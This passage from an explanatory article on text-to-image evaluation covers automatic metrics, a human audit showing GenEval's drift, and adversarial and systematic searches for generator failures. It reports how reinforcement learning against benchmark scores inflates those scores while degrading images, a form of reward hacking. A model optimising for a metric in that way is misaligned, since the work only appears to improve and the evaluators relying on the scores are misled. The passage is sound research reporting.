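*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Stanford project, was much broader. It introduced HEIM, a benchmark that covers 12 aspects of image generation, including prompt alignment, image quality, originality, reasoning, bias, toxicity, speed and how well a model handles typing errors or languages other than English. By the researchers' count, earlier tests had covered only 11% of the combinations of model and aspect. They ran 26 models with default settings on 62 scenarios, which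 are sets of prompts such as everyday captions, logos or historical figures. At least five people rated each image in the human evaluation, and the team published the images and the ratings.

No model in HEIM was best at everything. DALL-E 2 had the highest human rating for prompt alignment, 4.4 out of 5, but its rating dropped 2.6 points when the prompts were in Hindi. It was also among the more gender-biased models. People gave real photographs 4.48 out of 5 for realism, and no model scored above 3. HEIM listed Stable Diffusion 1.4 twice, once alone and once with Promptist, a program that rewrites prompts. The version with Promptist made more attractive images with a similar alignment score, and separate entries are the right way to show that.

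Much of HEIM consists of ratings and win rates. A model's win rate is the chance that it beats a randomly chosen rival on some measure, so it only shows how the model compares with others. DALL-E 2 had a 99% win rate on reasoning, which covers objects, counts and positions, but on one set of reasoning prompts it drew the right content only 47.2% of the time. That was the best result of any model.

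HEIM counted the requests that OpenAI's system rejected as a measure of how often DALL-E 2 can make inappropriate images. But a rejection doesn't show what the model would have drawn, so this measure can't distinguish a cautious filter from an unsafe generator.

Lee and colleagues found only weak correlations between automatic measures and human ratings: 0.42 for alignment, 0.59 for realism and 0.39 for attractiveness. Hall, Mañas and colleagues at Meta (2024) later presented *EvalGIM*, a library for running many tests at once, and found that model rankings, including which model comes first, could change with the measure and the set of prompts. They called HEIM the main framework of its kind but warned that such collections can quickly become outdated because they rarely add new measures.

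HEIM's original results cover models available in July 2023. HEIM is part of HELM, Stanford's larger framework for evaluating AI models, which went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers still fix serious bugs but will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. HELM's documentation page *HEIM (Text-to-image Model Evaluation)* warns that the full leaderboard can't currently be reproduced, and the maintainers have disabled one of the toxicity measures so that the rest will run.

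The maintainers also warn that tests may stop working as companies withdraw old models. Nobody can make new images with a withdrawn model, so published images and ratings like HEIM's are the only way left to check its scores.

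## How do benchmarks score images automatically, and can the scores be trusted?

Two print shop employees can score 200 posters by hand, but a research team comparing eight generators on hundreds of prompts needs thousands of scores, and new ones whenever a model changes. Most benchmarks therefore use a program to score images. HEIM's automatic measures agreed only weakly with human ratings in 2023. Newer methods do better, but they all make mistakes, and some of these matter more as generators improve.

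### Scoring one picture

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example prompt "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep". The prompt has five atoms, or checkable elements: the pigs, the sheep, the number three, the colour pink and the jump. If a generator produces an attractive picture of two pink pigs jumping over a sheep, four atoms are right and the count is wrong.

FID, the measure in the large study of seeds, can't score this picture, because it compares whole sets of images. A researcher collects tens of thousands of generated images and a reference set of real photographs, and runs them all through an older image classifier called Inception-v3, which turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. The formula compares the two sets of lists:

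FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^(1/2))

Here μr and μg are the average lists for the real and the generated images, Σr and Σg are their covariance matrices, which record how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The formula doesn't use the prompts, so giving every prompt another prompt's picture would not change the FID.

FID has also stopped being a good guide to how real the images look. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared real photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with ImageNet's own training photographs and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower. That would make their images more realistic than photographs, yet people can still tell the two apart. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that using more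 computation on each image made the images visibly sharper but worsened the FID measured against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

CLIPScore does compare one image with its prompt. CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers v and the text into a list t, and CLIPScore measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

CLIPScore = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Chen, Ross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* that CLIP is good at matching a picture to the right words but much worse at judging how those words fit together. If the prompt asked for three pink pigs jumping over a sheep, a picture with only two pigs would probably score about as well as a correct one, and so might a picture of a sheep jumping over three pink pigs.

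GenEval, by Ghosh and colleagues, checks each object separately. It uses an object detector, a program that outlines and names the objects in an image, to find the objects the prompt mentions. For counting prompts, GenEval uses only outlines with a confidence of at least 0.9, because the detector tends to report extra objects at low confidence. For position, it compares the centres of two objects and requires a minimum distance between them. For colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to choose the best-fitting colour name. An image passes only if everything the prompt specifies is correct.

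GenEval could not score the prompt about jumping pigs. Its detector recognizes only the 80 kinds of object in the COCO dataset, which include sheep but not pigs, and GenEval has no check for jumping. If a prompt asked for three cows and the detector found two, GenEval would fail the picture and report the count.

TIFA replaces the detector with questions. A language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, such as "How many pigs are there?" A visual question answering (VQA) model, which answers questions about pictures, then answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers that match:

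score = (1/N) · Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

Here aᵢ is the expected answer to question i, âᵢ is the VQA model's answer, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. With one question per atom, the picture of two pigs scores 4/5, or 80%. The Davidsonian Scene Graph method also asks questions, but it splits the prompt into single yes-or-no facts and records which facts depend on others. If the answer to "Are there pigs?" is no, then "Are the pigs pink?" also counts as wrong. Both methods rely on a language model to write the questions, and it can leave out part of a long prompt.

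VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the prompt, instead of a list. The score is the probability that a visual question-answering model gives to the answer "yes". This works for any prompt and reflects the model's uncertainty as a number between 0 and 1, but a low score doesn't show whether the count or the colour was wrong.

Kamath and colleagues combined the last two ideas in Soft-TIFA. It asks one question per atom, written from a template so that none goes missing, and records the probability p of the right answer instead of a plain match. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of correct atoms. To estimate whether the whole image is correct, Soft-TIFA uses the geometric mean, which one bad atom pulls down much further:

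(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the model gives 0.99 for the pigs, 0.98 for the sheep, 0.97 for pink, 0.90 for the jump and 0.10 for the number three. The arithmetic mean is 0.79 and the geometric mean is 0.61.

| Method | Result for the picture with two pigs | Does the result show what went wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| FID | None, since it scores only sets of images | No |
| CLIPScore | One similarity, probably close to that of a correct picture | No |
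| GenEval | None, since the detector has no category for pigs | Yes, for objects it can detect |
| TIFA | 80% | Yes |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 80% | Yes |
| VQAScore | One probability | No |
| Soft-TIFA | 79% by atom, 61% for the whole prompt | Yes |
| A person | Four of five atoms; the whole prompt is wrong | Yes |

The methods also differ in how well they match human ratings. Chen and colleagues compared them on 800 images that people had rated from 1 to 5, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if a score ranks the images in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. CLIPScore reached 0.28, TIFA 0.46, the Davidsonian Scene Graph 0.57, and VQAScore 0.71 with a model trained for this task. When VQAScore used five general models instead, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of method. All 800 images came from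 generators of 2022 or earlier, so these results don't show how well the methods work on images from newer generators.

### The GenEval audit

When Ghosh and colleagues introduced GenEval in 2023, they tested it against 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. It agreed with people on 83% of the images, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore, with a cutoff tuned separately for each kind of prompt, agreed with people on 80% overall but was 22 points behind GenEval on counting. Developers adopted GenEval widely, and many papers reported gains of two or three points over the previous best model.

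Kamath and colleagues repeated the check in 2025 on eight generators. Each made one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, and the six whose developers had trained them with prompt rewriting made a second set from longer, rewritten prompts. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and the majority judgment was used. The annotators also answered a separate question about image quality, which helped them avoid confusing it with prompt alignment. All three agreed on 85.1% of the images.

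| Generator | People | GenEval | Gap | People, rewritten prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 5.4 | 85.9% | 79.2% | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 7.4 | 92.8% | 82.5% | 10.3 |
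| FLUX.1 [dev] | 73.1% | 62.9% | 10.1 | 95.3% | 79.6% | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 8.9 | 95.1% | 86.1% | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 11.0 | 94.8% | 87.2% | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 17.7 | 96.7% | 82.1% | 14.6 |

For the two oldest generators, GenEval's scores were within about three points of the human scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's 2025 generator, GenEval's score was 17.7 points below the human score. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, the growing distance between a fixed automatic score and human judgement as models change. An error that large can easily hide a gain of two or three points, and it also changed the ranking. GenEval put Gemini six points behind Qwen-Image, while people put it ahead by about four images out of 553, which is effectively a tie.

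Rewriting the prompts also made a large difference. People accepted 73.1% of FLUX.1's images from the original prompts and 95.3% from the rewritten ones, so two teams could correctly report failure rates of 27% and 5% for the same model.

The audit also shows that GenEval is saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them. With rewritten prompts, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from the four best models. That is a difference of about 11 images, too small to rank the models with confidence. FLUX.1 came out in August 2024, so the benchmark had been close to its limit for over a year while its automatic scores suggested there was still much room for improvement.

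### Why a fixed detector falls behind

Part of the gap is plain arithmetic. Suppose GenEval marks 17% of all images wrongly, whether they are correct or not, as the 83% agreement suggests. If people accept a share h of a generator's images, GenEval will report

0.83h + 0.17(1 − h) = 0.17 + 0.66h

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, with h = 42.5%, this gives 45.1%, and GenEval's actual score was 44.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it gives 78.4%, compared with an actual score of 75.4%. So a large gap would have opened even if the program had kept making mistakes at the same rate. With a mediocre generator, the bad images that GenEval passes offset the good ones that it fails. A very good generator makes too few bad images to offset the wrongly failed ones, and a perfect generator would score only 83%.

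GenEval's error rate also depends on the generator, though. It scored Gemini and Qwen-Image six points apart when people accepted almost equal shares of their images. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to a change in the images. The detector was trained on COCO's photographs and hasn't changed since, while generators now produce more varied styles and viewpoints. Ghosh and colleagues had already found in 2023 that the detector had trouble with clip art and with overlapping objects of the same kind, and that holes in an object could cause errors in the colour check.

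Some of the rules can also produce wrong scores. A suitcase under a table overlaps the table in the picture, so the position rule will probably reject a sensible image. A blue carrot is also hard to score, because the more closely a generator follows the prompt, the less the result looks like the carrots in the detector's training photographs.

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, made 2,212 images for GenEval's prompts with a system that checks and corrects its own output. GenEval failed 227 of them, but GPT-5.5 re-examined those and judged that 190, or 84%, met the prompt. The wrongly failed images included a backpack that the detector had missed and a set of four microwaves that it had counted as three. If GPT-5.5 was right every time, the failure rate would drop from 10.3% to 1.7%.

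This re-check used another model as the judge and covered only failed images, so it couldn't find any that GenEval had wrongly passed. But the human audit also suggests that GenEval fails many correct images. GenEval failed about 136 of Gemini's 553 images, while people rejected only about 38, so at least 98 of the 136 (72%) must have been correct.

### What counts as one success?

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 as a harder replacement for GenEval. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of atoms (separately checkable details) from 3 to 10. Templates randomly combine 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO's list, with 18 colours, materials and patterns, nine relations such as "behind" and "chasing", and counts from two to seven. One resulting prompt asks for a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. For half of the benchmark, one person per image marked which atoms were correct.

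Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts got the best result. It drew 85.3% of the atoms correctly, but only 35.8% of its images had every atom right. Both figures describe the same pictures. If each atom had an 85.3% chance of being right, independently of the others, an image with n atoms would be completely right with probability 0.853^n. That is 62% for three atoms and 20% for ten, and the average over the eight lengths is

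(0.853³ + 0.853⁴ + … + 0.853¹⁰) / 8 ≈ 0.38

The real figure is close to this 38%, so small chances of error adding up are enough to explain why Qwen-Image failed on most long prompts, without any special weakness. A developer can report atoms to get a more impressive number, and a critic can get a worse one by reporting whole prompts or adding longer ones. Somebody who needs a correct picture should look at the rate for whole prompts about as long as those they plan to write.

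Atoms also differ in difficulty. Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly relative to each other only 60% of the time. In the pig example, a picture of a pig standing beside a sheep earns two atoms out of five. A model can therefore get a high atom score on a prompt that names many objects even if it gets the rest of the prompt wrong.

On this benchmark, Soft-TIFA agreed with people better than rival metrics did. Kamath and colleagues measured agreement with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. But AUROC measures only how well the scores rank images, so the scores themselves can still be too high or too low, as a comparison on the original prompts shows.

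| Generator | Atoms right, people | Atoms right, Soft-TIFA | Whole prompt right, people | Whole prompt right, Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7% | 40.8% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3% | 50.1% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8% | 69.7% | 14.3% | 22.8% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 67.0% | 67.1% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 80.8% | 26.8% | 33.8% |
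| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 82.8% | 31.0% | 44.6% |

For the newer models, the atom scores are close to people's. The prompt scores are all too high, and Gemini's is off by 13.6 points, almost as large an error as GenEval's. Much of this comes from the geometric mean, which gives the picture with two pigs 0.61 although a person would count it as a failure. Soft-TIFA's prompt score is useful for ranking models, but subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a failure rate.

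A newer judge doesn't end the drift either. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the same VQA model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each agreed well with people on generators older than itself and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because a short question about one atom is easier to answer for an unfamiliar kind of image, but the researchers warn that it may drift in time. They also advise against judges such as GPT-4o, because the owner can change or withdraw the model, and then nobody could reproduce the scores.

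### Typical pictures and unstable scores

Some scoring mistakes follow a pattern. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested whether automatic judges give higher scores to typical-looking pictures. They made pairs of images for prompts such as an animal near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks in the background. One image met the prompt but showed an unusual example, such as a penguin where most people would imagine a robin. The other showed a typical example but broke the prompt in a small way, such as having the wrong number of stalks.

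On 1,000 such pairs, CLIPScore rated the wrong picture at least as high as the right one 72% of the time. PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images, did so 70% of the time. VQAScore and GPT-4o each made this error on more than 45% of pairs, and GPT-5 on 24%. Five people with machine learning experience rated a smaller set and always scored the right picture higher.

Random choice would give 50%, so CLIPScore and PickScore clearly favored the typical picture. The results for VQAScore and GPT-4o are harder to interpret, because judges that fail to detect an extra bamboo stalk could also produce them. The researchers designed the pairs to cause errors, so the rates don't apply to ordinary images, but the bias is worrying for tests like GenEval 2 that deliberately ask for unusual things. If the prompt asks for a jumping pig, a judge with this bias might reward the more typical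 picture of a pig standing in a field.

Scores can also change when an image is altered too slightly for anyone to see. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, changed the scores by adding one to every pixel value below the maximum, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Method (scores out of 100) | Average change per image | Largest change |
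|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 |
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 3.09 | 50.00 |

If a prompt has only two yes-or-no questions, one changed answer moves the image's score by 50 points. Most of these changes should cancel out over hundreds of images, but they matter more when a program uses the score to choose the best of several images, or to accept or reject a single one.

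Zhang and Wan also scored four generators on 1,000 captions with three different seeds. VQAScore ranked them in the same order each time, while the other two methods each swapped a pair of models. A swap alone doesn't prove that a method is bad, since any method can swap two equally good models. CLIPScore's main weakness was that it barely separated the models. It scored Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) at 25.8 and Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) at 26.4, while VQAScore gave them 76.3 and 91.2.

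An average score can mislead even if the scoring method is sound. By VQAScore, PixArt-Sigma was significantly better than Stable Diffusion XL on average, but it scored higher on only 49% of the prompts. It must have won by larger margins on some prompts, so a user with one prompt would have had no better odds of getting the higher-scoring image from PixArt-Sigma.

### Training a model on its own test

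So far the generators in these tests have been indifferent to the judge. Many developers now train a generator directly on a benchmark's score with reinforcement learning. The generator makes a group of images for a prompt, the scoring program grades them, and the training makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) shows how GenEval's checks become a reward. For counting, the reward is

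r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_gen is the number of objects that the detector finds and N_ref is the number that the prompt asked for. Two pigs instead of three would earn 0.67, so the model gets some credit for coming close.

Training on the score raises it very quickly. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A later variant reached 0.97. Some of this improvement must be real, since a model can't score well on counting prompts without drawing roughly the right number of things. But by the calculation above, even a perfect generator would score only about 0.83 if the detector misread its images as often as it did in 2023. The training probably also teaches a model to draw objects in the way the detector recognises most easily.

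Training can raise a benchmark score while making the images worse. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1 [dev] with Flow-GRPO and examined the images along the way. The GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and then to 0.89. Meanwhile, ratings from another automatic judge, UnifiedReward, fell from 3.62 to 3.51 for coherence and from 3.24 to 3.09 for style, on a scale of 1 to 5. Backgrounds and details disappeared until the images were almost flat drawings. UnifiedReward's rating for prompt alignment still went up, because GenEval's prompts ask only for a few objects and never mention the details that were lost.

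The researchers ran a similar test on lettering, with a text-reading program as the scorer. Training raised the program's score from 0.58 to 0.87 and then to 0.95, but the words became bigger and straighter until they crowded out the rest of the picture. In one case, a map turned into a giant banner. This time they also asked 21 people to choose the best image from each set of four: one from the original model, one from each of the two stages of Flow-GRPO training, and one from GDRO, the researchers' own training method.

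| Model | Text-reading score | Chosen for image quality | Chosen for prompt alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.58 | 33.1% | 26.7% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier stage | 0.87 | 17.9% | 16.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later stage | 0.95 | 8.1% | 9.5% |

People who judged the accuracy of the text called it a tie between the trained models 83% of the time. So the rise from 0.87 to 0.95 brought no improvement they could see, and it greatly reduced quality. The study was small, with 20 sets of images, and the team that ran it was promoting a rival method. Nobody has run the same human test on the models trained with GenEval's score. For those models, the evidence of damage is the pictures themselves and a drop of about 0.1 in UnifiedReward's coherence rating.

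UnifiedReward is only moderately good at telling clean images from defective ones. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images in which only one had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb. With half credit for ties, UnifiedReward picked the clean image 65% of the time. A widely used aesthetic score did so 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the object detector Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

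Hong and colleagues also trained a generator, Janus-Pro, on several scores separately. Each time, the model improved on the kind of score it was trained on and got worse on others. Training on HPS, a model that predicts human preferences, gave garish colours, and training on the detector gave plain scenes with an object in the middle. Training on any of the scores produced distorted objects, such as a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining two scores helped only partly. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the images collapsed into extreme colours at around step 160 of training, but the preference score kept rising.

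Yang and colleagues even trained a generator directly on FID, lowering its score to 0.72, less than half that of real photographs. When they instead trained on comparisons made by newer image models, the pictures looked better but the FID was worse.

Within six months of GenEval 2's release, researchers were training models to score well on it. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training FLUX.1 [dev] on the benchmark and reported that image quality suffered, though less with the paper's own method. Others have trained on the benchmark's 800 prompts, as described in the previous section.

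A system can also optimize for a score without any training. Mun and colleagues' system breaks a prompt into checks similar to atoms, inspects each image against them, then edits it or tries again, up to 32 times. This raised FLUX.2-Klein's Soft-TIFA score for whole prompts from 34% to 71%. Most of the gain came from counting, where the share of correct atoms rose from 58% to 85%. Verbs such as "chasing" improved only from 38% to 42%.

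They then showed 25 volunteers 800 pairs of images made from the 200 prompts of DrawBench, an older and more varied set. Counting ties as half, the volunteers preferred the system's images to ordinary ones 51% of the time for quality and 54% for prompt alignment, and neither result was statistically significant. Nobody asked people about the GenEval 2 images, so the gain there could be real. But the system's first step, turning the prompt into checks, caught every requirement in 98% of GenEval 2's prompts and only 74% of DrawBench's. Its advantage probably depends on prompts as regular as GenEval 2's templates.

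### What has helped so far

Some remedies avoid relying on a single fixed comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing images in six feature spaces instead of Inception's alone, and dividing each distance by the distance that real photographs get. On this scale real photographs score 1 and the best generator scores 1.89, so generators no longer falsely appear to have overtaken photographs. *AdvFD* (2026) updates part of the comparison during training, so that the generator can't exploit a fixed weakness for long.

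Wang and colleagues correct the benchmark score by multiplying it by a term that falls when UnifiedReward's ratings fall. Training raised FLUX.1's GenEval score from 0.62 to 0.89 but left its corrected score almost unchanged, at 0.465 before and 0.464 after. The correction is only as reliable as UnifiedReward's ratings, and a developer could also train on the corrected score.

Other researchers have tried to fix one known fault in automatic judges. Roy and colleagues trained a judge, ProtoScore, on 10,000 pairs of the kind they devised. It preferred the typical but wrong picture in 32% of cases, an error rate far lower than CLIPScore's but higher than GPT-5's. Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward uses a general model to check whether a picture contains anything unrealistic, with instructions that a program tuned on about 200 examples. It chose the clean image in 80% of their pairs, and adding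 it to the scores used in training made images more realistic in every combination they tried.

Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) aim for a more general judge in *DynEval*. They had a very large model write and answer questions about images, then used 250,000 of the results to train small judges to do the same for any prompt and to check images for distortions. Across 11 benchmarks, their judge agreed with people better overall than existing judges. Training it required no human ratings, which keeps the cost down, but it will also have learned the large model's mistakes.

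Fixed prompts are another weakness, since developers can train on them and they become too easy for good models. In the system by Chen and colleagues, a language model that can read images writes new prompts during the test, making them harder step by step based on the generator's earlier results. With only 20 prompts, it came close to the rankings of eight generators on three established benchmarks, which use 28 to 105 times as many. One of the three was GenEval, so matching the established rankings doesn't prove that the new ones are right. Developers can also still train against the judge, and failure rates are no longer comparable when each generator gets its own prompts.

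The most dependable remedy is to have people check some of the marks, which takes less work than a full audit. For a good generator, most of the errors are among the few images the program marked as failures. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, people could have recovered nearly all of the 17.7 points by checking 136 images instead of 553. A random sample of the passed images would then show how many bad ones had slipped through. The check has to be repeated for each new generator because the program's mistakes differ between generators.

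## How are failures found that nobody thought to test for?

People who check a program's scores can correct its mistakes, but they can't find an error that none of the prompts brings out. GenEval tests objects, counts, colours and positions, so a generator could score 100% on it and still draw people with three legs. Longer lists include more kinds of error, but FineGRAIN's and Parti's include only errors that somebody had already noticed. FineGRAIN's 27 failure modes came from users' complaints, and Parti's list came from its makers' own experiments.

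Since 2023, researchers have built programs that search for failures instead of working through a prepared list. These programs have to decide whether an image is wrong, and they can make mistakes. The number of failures a search reports therefore means little unless we also know what share of them people confirmed.

### Two searches from 2023

Many generators of the time passed the prompt through the text half of CLIP and worked from the list of numbers that came out. If two sentences with different meanings produce nearly the same numbers, the generator can't draw both correctly. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used this to look for failures without making any images. Their system, MultiMon, worked in three steps:

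1. It compared all the captions in a large collection and kept the 150 pairs that CLIP treated as most alike, although a second text model rated them as different.
2. GPT-4 read these pairs and described the patterns it found, such as ignoring the word "not" or confusing "a few" with "many".
3. GPT-4 then wrote new pairs of sentences for each pattern.

This method produced 14 patterns of failure from two collections of captions. Earlier research had already found some of them, but they weren't easy to guess. When Tong and colleagues asked language models for likely failures without showing them the caption pairs, the models named only two of the 14.

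The researchers gave 100 of the new pairs to four image generators, and two of them marked the images without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, so one pair in five was a false alarm. For a version of the system that started from random captions, at least one image was wrong for 20% of the pairs. The share of individual images that were wrong could be as low as 40%, because a generator that draws the same picture for "a few cups" and "many cups" gets one of the two right.

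MultiMon can find only failures that start in the text encoder. It would miss hands with six fingers, because the encoder encodes the word "hand" correctly.

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversarial search, which changes the input step by step in whatever direction makes the output worse. The search started from a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and used several image classifiers to estimate how clearly the picture showed a cat. One version made small changes to the random starting noise to lower that estimate. Another added up to ten words to the prompt, using a language model to propose words that would sound natural.

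The search may fool the classifiers even when the picture is fine. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifiers counted every noise search as a success, but people confirmed only 80.7% of the failures. For an ordinary adversarial attack, people confirmed 12.5%. Much of the improvement came from adding a classifier that uses only the outlines of objects. In a smaller test, people confirmed 32.5% of the failures without that classifier and 77.5% with it.

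The word search was harder. An attempt succeeded if people judged more than 10 of 100 images for the new prompt to be wrong, which happened in 59.8% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model usually handled "a cat and fish" well, but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the images had no cat. With "a cat chasing a dog", 66% had no cat. Earlier critics had concentrated on prompts that combine several objects, and few would have suspected that a verb could cause the model to leave one out.

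This kind of search needs the model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't run it on a commercial generator.

### Mapping failures by the hundred thousand

A more systematic method needs only the ability to make images, but it needs a great many. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vocabulary of 758 things to draw and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials, actions and weather. Its program starts with one thing, such as a dog, and makes 25 images of it. A judge model then answers multiple-choice questions about each image. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the program records a failure region.

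If "dog" fails, the program skips "jumping dog" and every other prompt that adds to it. If "dog" passes, the program tries it with one attribute and then with two. It therefore records only the smallest combinations that fail, which makes the cause easier to find than in a long prompt with several possible faults. A small model trained on the results so far predicts which combinations will fail, and testing those first roughly doubled the speed of finding failures.

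| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5: combinations tested | Failure regions | SDXL Turbo: combinations tested | Failure regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thing | 758 | 162 (21%) | 758 | 91 (12%) |
| With one attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72%) |
| With two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37%) |
| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 (56%) | 1,040,415 | 439,942 (42%) |

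SDXL Turbo, the better model, has many more failure regions because Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed earlier and the program therefore skipped more of its longer prompts. The researchers point out that the totals can't be used to rank the two models for this reason.

The 80% rule also becomes looser as prompts include more attributes, because it averages over all the answers. Suppose the generator always draws the right object. With one attribute, the combination fails if that attribute is wrong in more than 40% of the images. With two attributes, one of them can be wrong in 60% of the images and the combination still passes.

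Many of the failures are ones that few people would think to test for. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when the prompt asked for a paper helicopter. The researchers also tried some examples on newer models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, though it could draw a purple one. FLUX.1 [dev] often failed to make a camera grey but had no trouble with other colours.

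Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimated the judge's mistakes by comparing its answers with people's on five images for each word in the vocabulary. The judge agreed with people on 96% of the things and about 85% of the attributes (the paper gives 84% in one place and 86% in another). If the judge's mistakes were random, a perfect generator would score about 90% on prompts with one attribute and would almost never fall below 80%. But if the judge regularly misreads certain attributes, it could create thousands of false regions. The comparison covered single words, not regions, so the share of the 247,430 regions that people would confirm is unknown.

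To look for causes, the researchers randomly sampled a million items from Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data. The things and attributes that the model drew badly were, on average, rarer in the sample. This correlation suggests that a lack of examples causes many failures, but the researchers didn't test this by retraining the model with more examples. The model also drew some fairly common subjects badly, including badminton and sensors. The researchers suggest that the training images for these were poor or that the subjects are hard to draw.

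Mapping Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way took about 11 million images, which would cost $110,000 at one cent each. The search also still depends on a list, though a very long one. Every prompt has one subject, so the search can't reveal that the model leaves the cat out when asked for "a cat fighting a fish".

### Finding what a generator leaves out

Another approach compares generated images with real ones, without a list of things to check for. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bohacek, Fel and colleagues took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge collection from the web, and had four generators make a new image for each caption. An image-recognition model then turned each real and generated image into a list of numbers.

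A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from only a few active units at a time, so each unit tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers trained one with 32,000 units, which they call concepts, without choosing the concepts in advance. A person finds out what a unit responds to by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

For each concept k, they compared its average activation in the generated images, g, with its average in the real ones, r:

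δ(k) = 1 / (1 + e^(r − g))

A score of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both sets. The researchers say the generator suppresses a concept that scores below 0.1 and exaggerates one that scores above 0.9.

All four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) failed to reproduce the plain white background of documents. Other suppressed concepts included bird feeders and DVDs, and only Kandinsky left out pans. Exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wood textures and heavy shadows under animals. Scores for every generator leaned towards suppression.

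The scores of the two Stable Diffusion models had a correlation of 0.82, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 had correlations of only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. All four models learned from LAION-5B, so the training data can't explain all of their gaps. However, rare concepts tended to have larger gaps, which fits the evidence from *Failure Atlas*.

A gap isn't always an error, because web captions leave out much of what a photo shows, and a generator that omits a wooden table the caption didn't mention has still followed its prompt. The study's main results include examples of real omissions but no count of how many gaps people would accept as errors, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The method also misses anything the image-recognition model ignores. A sample of 10,000 images is small for rare things, since something that appears in one photo in 5,000 would turn up about twice.

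### Letting people mark whatever is wrong

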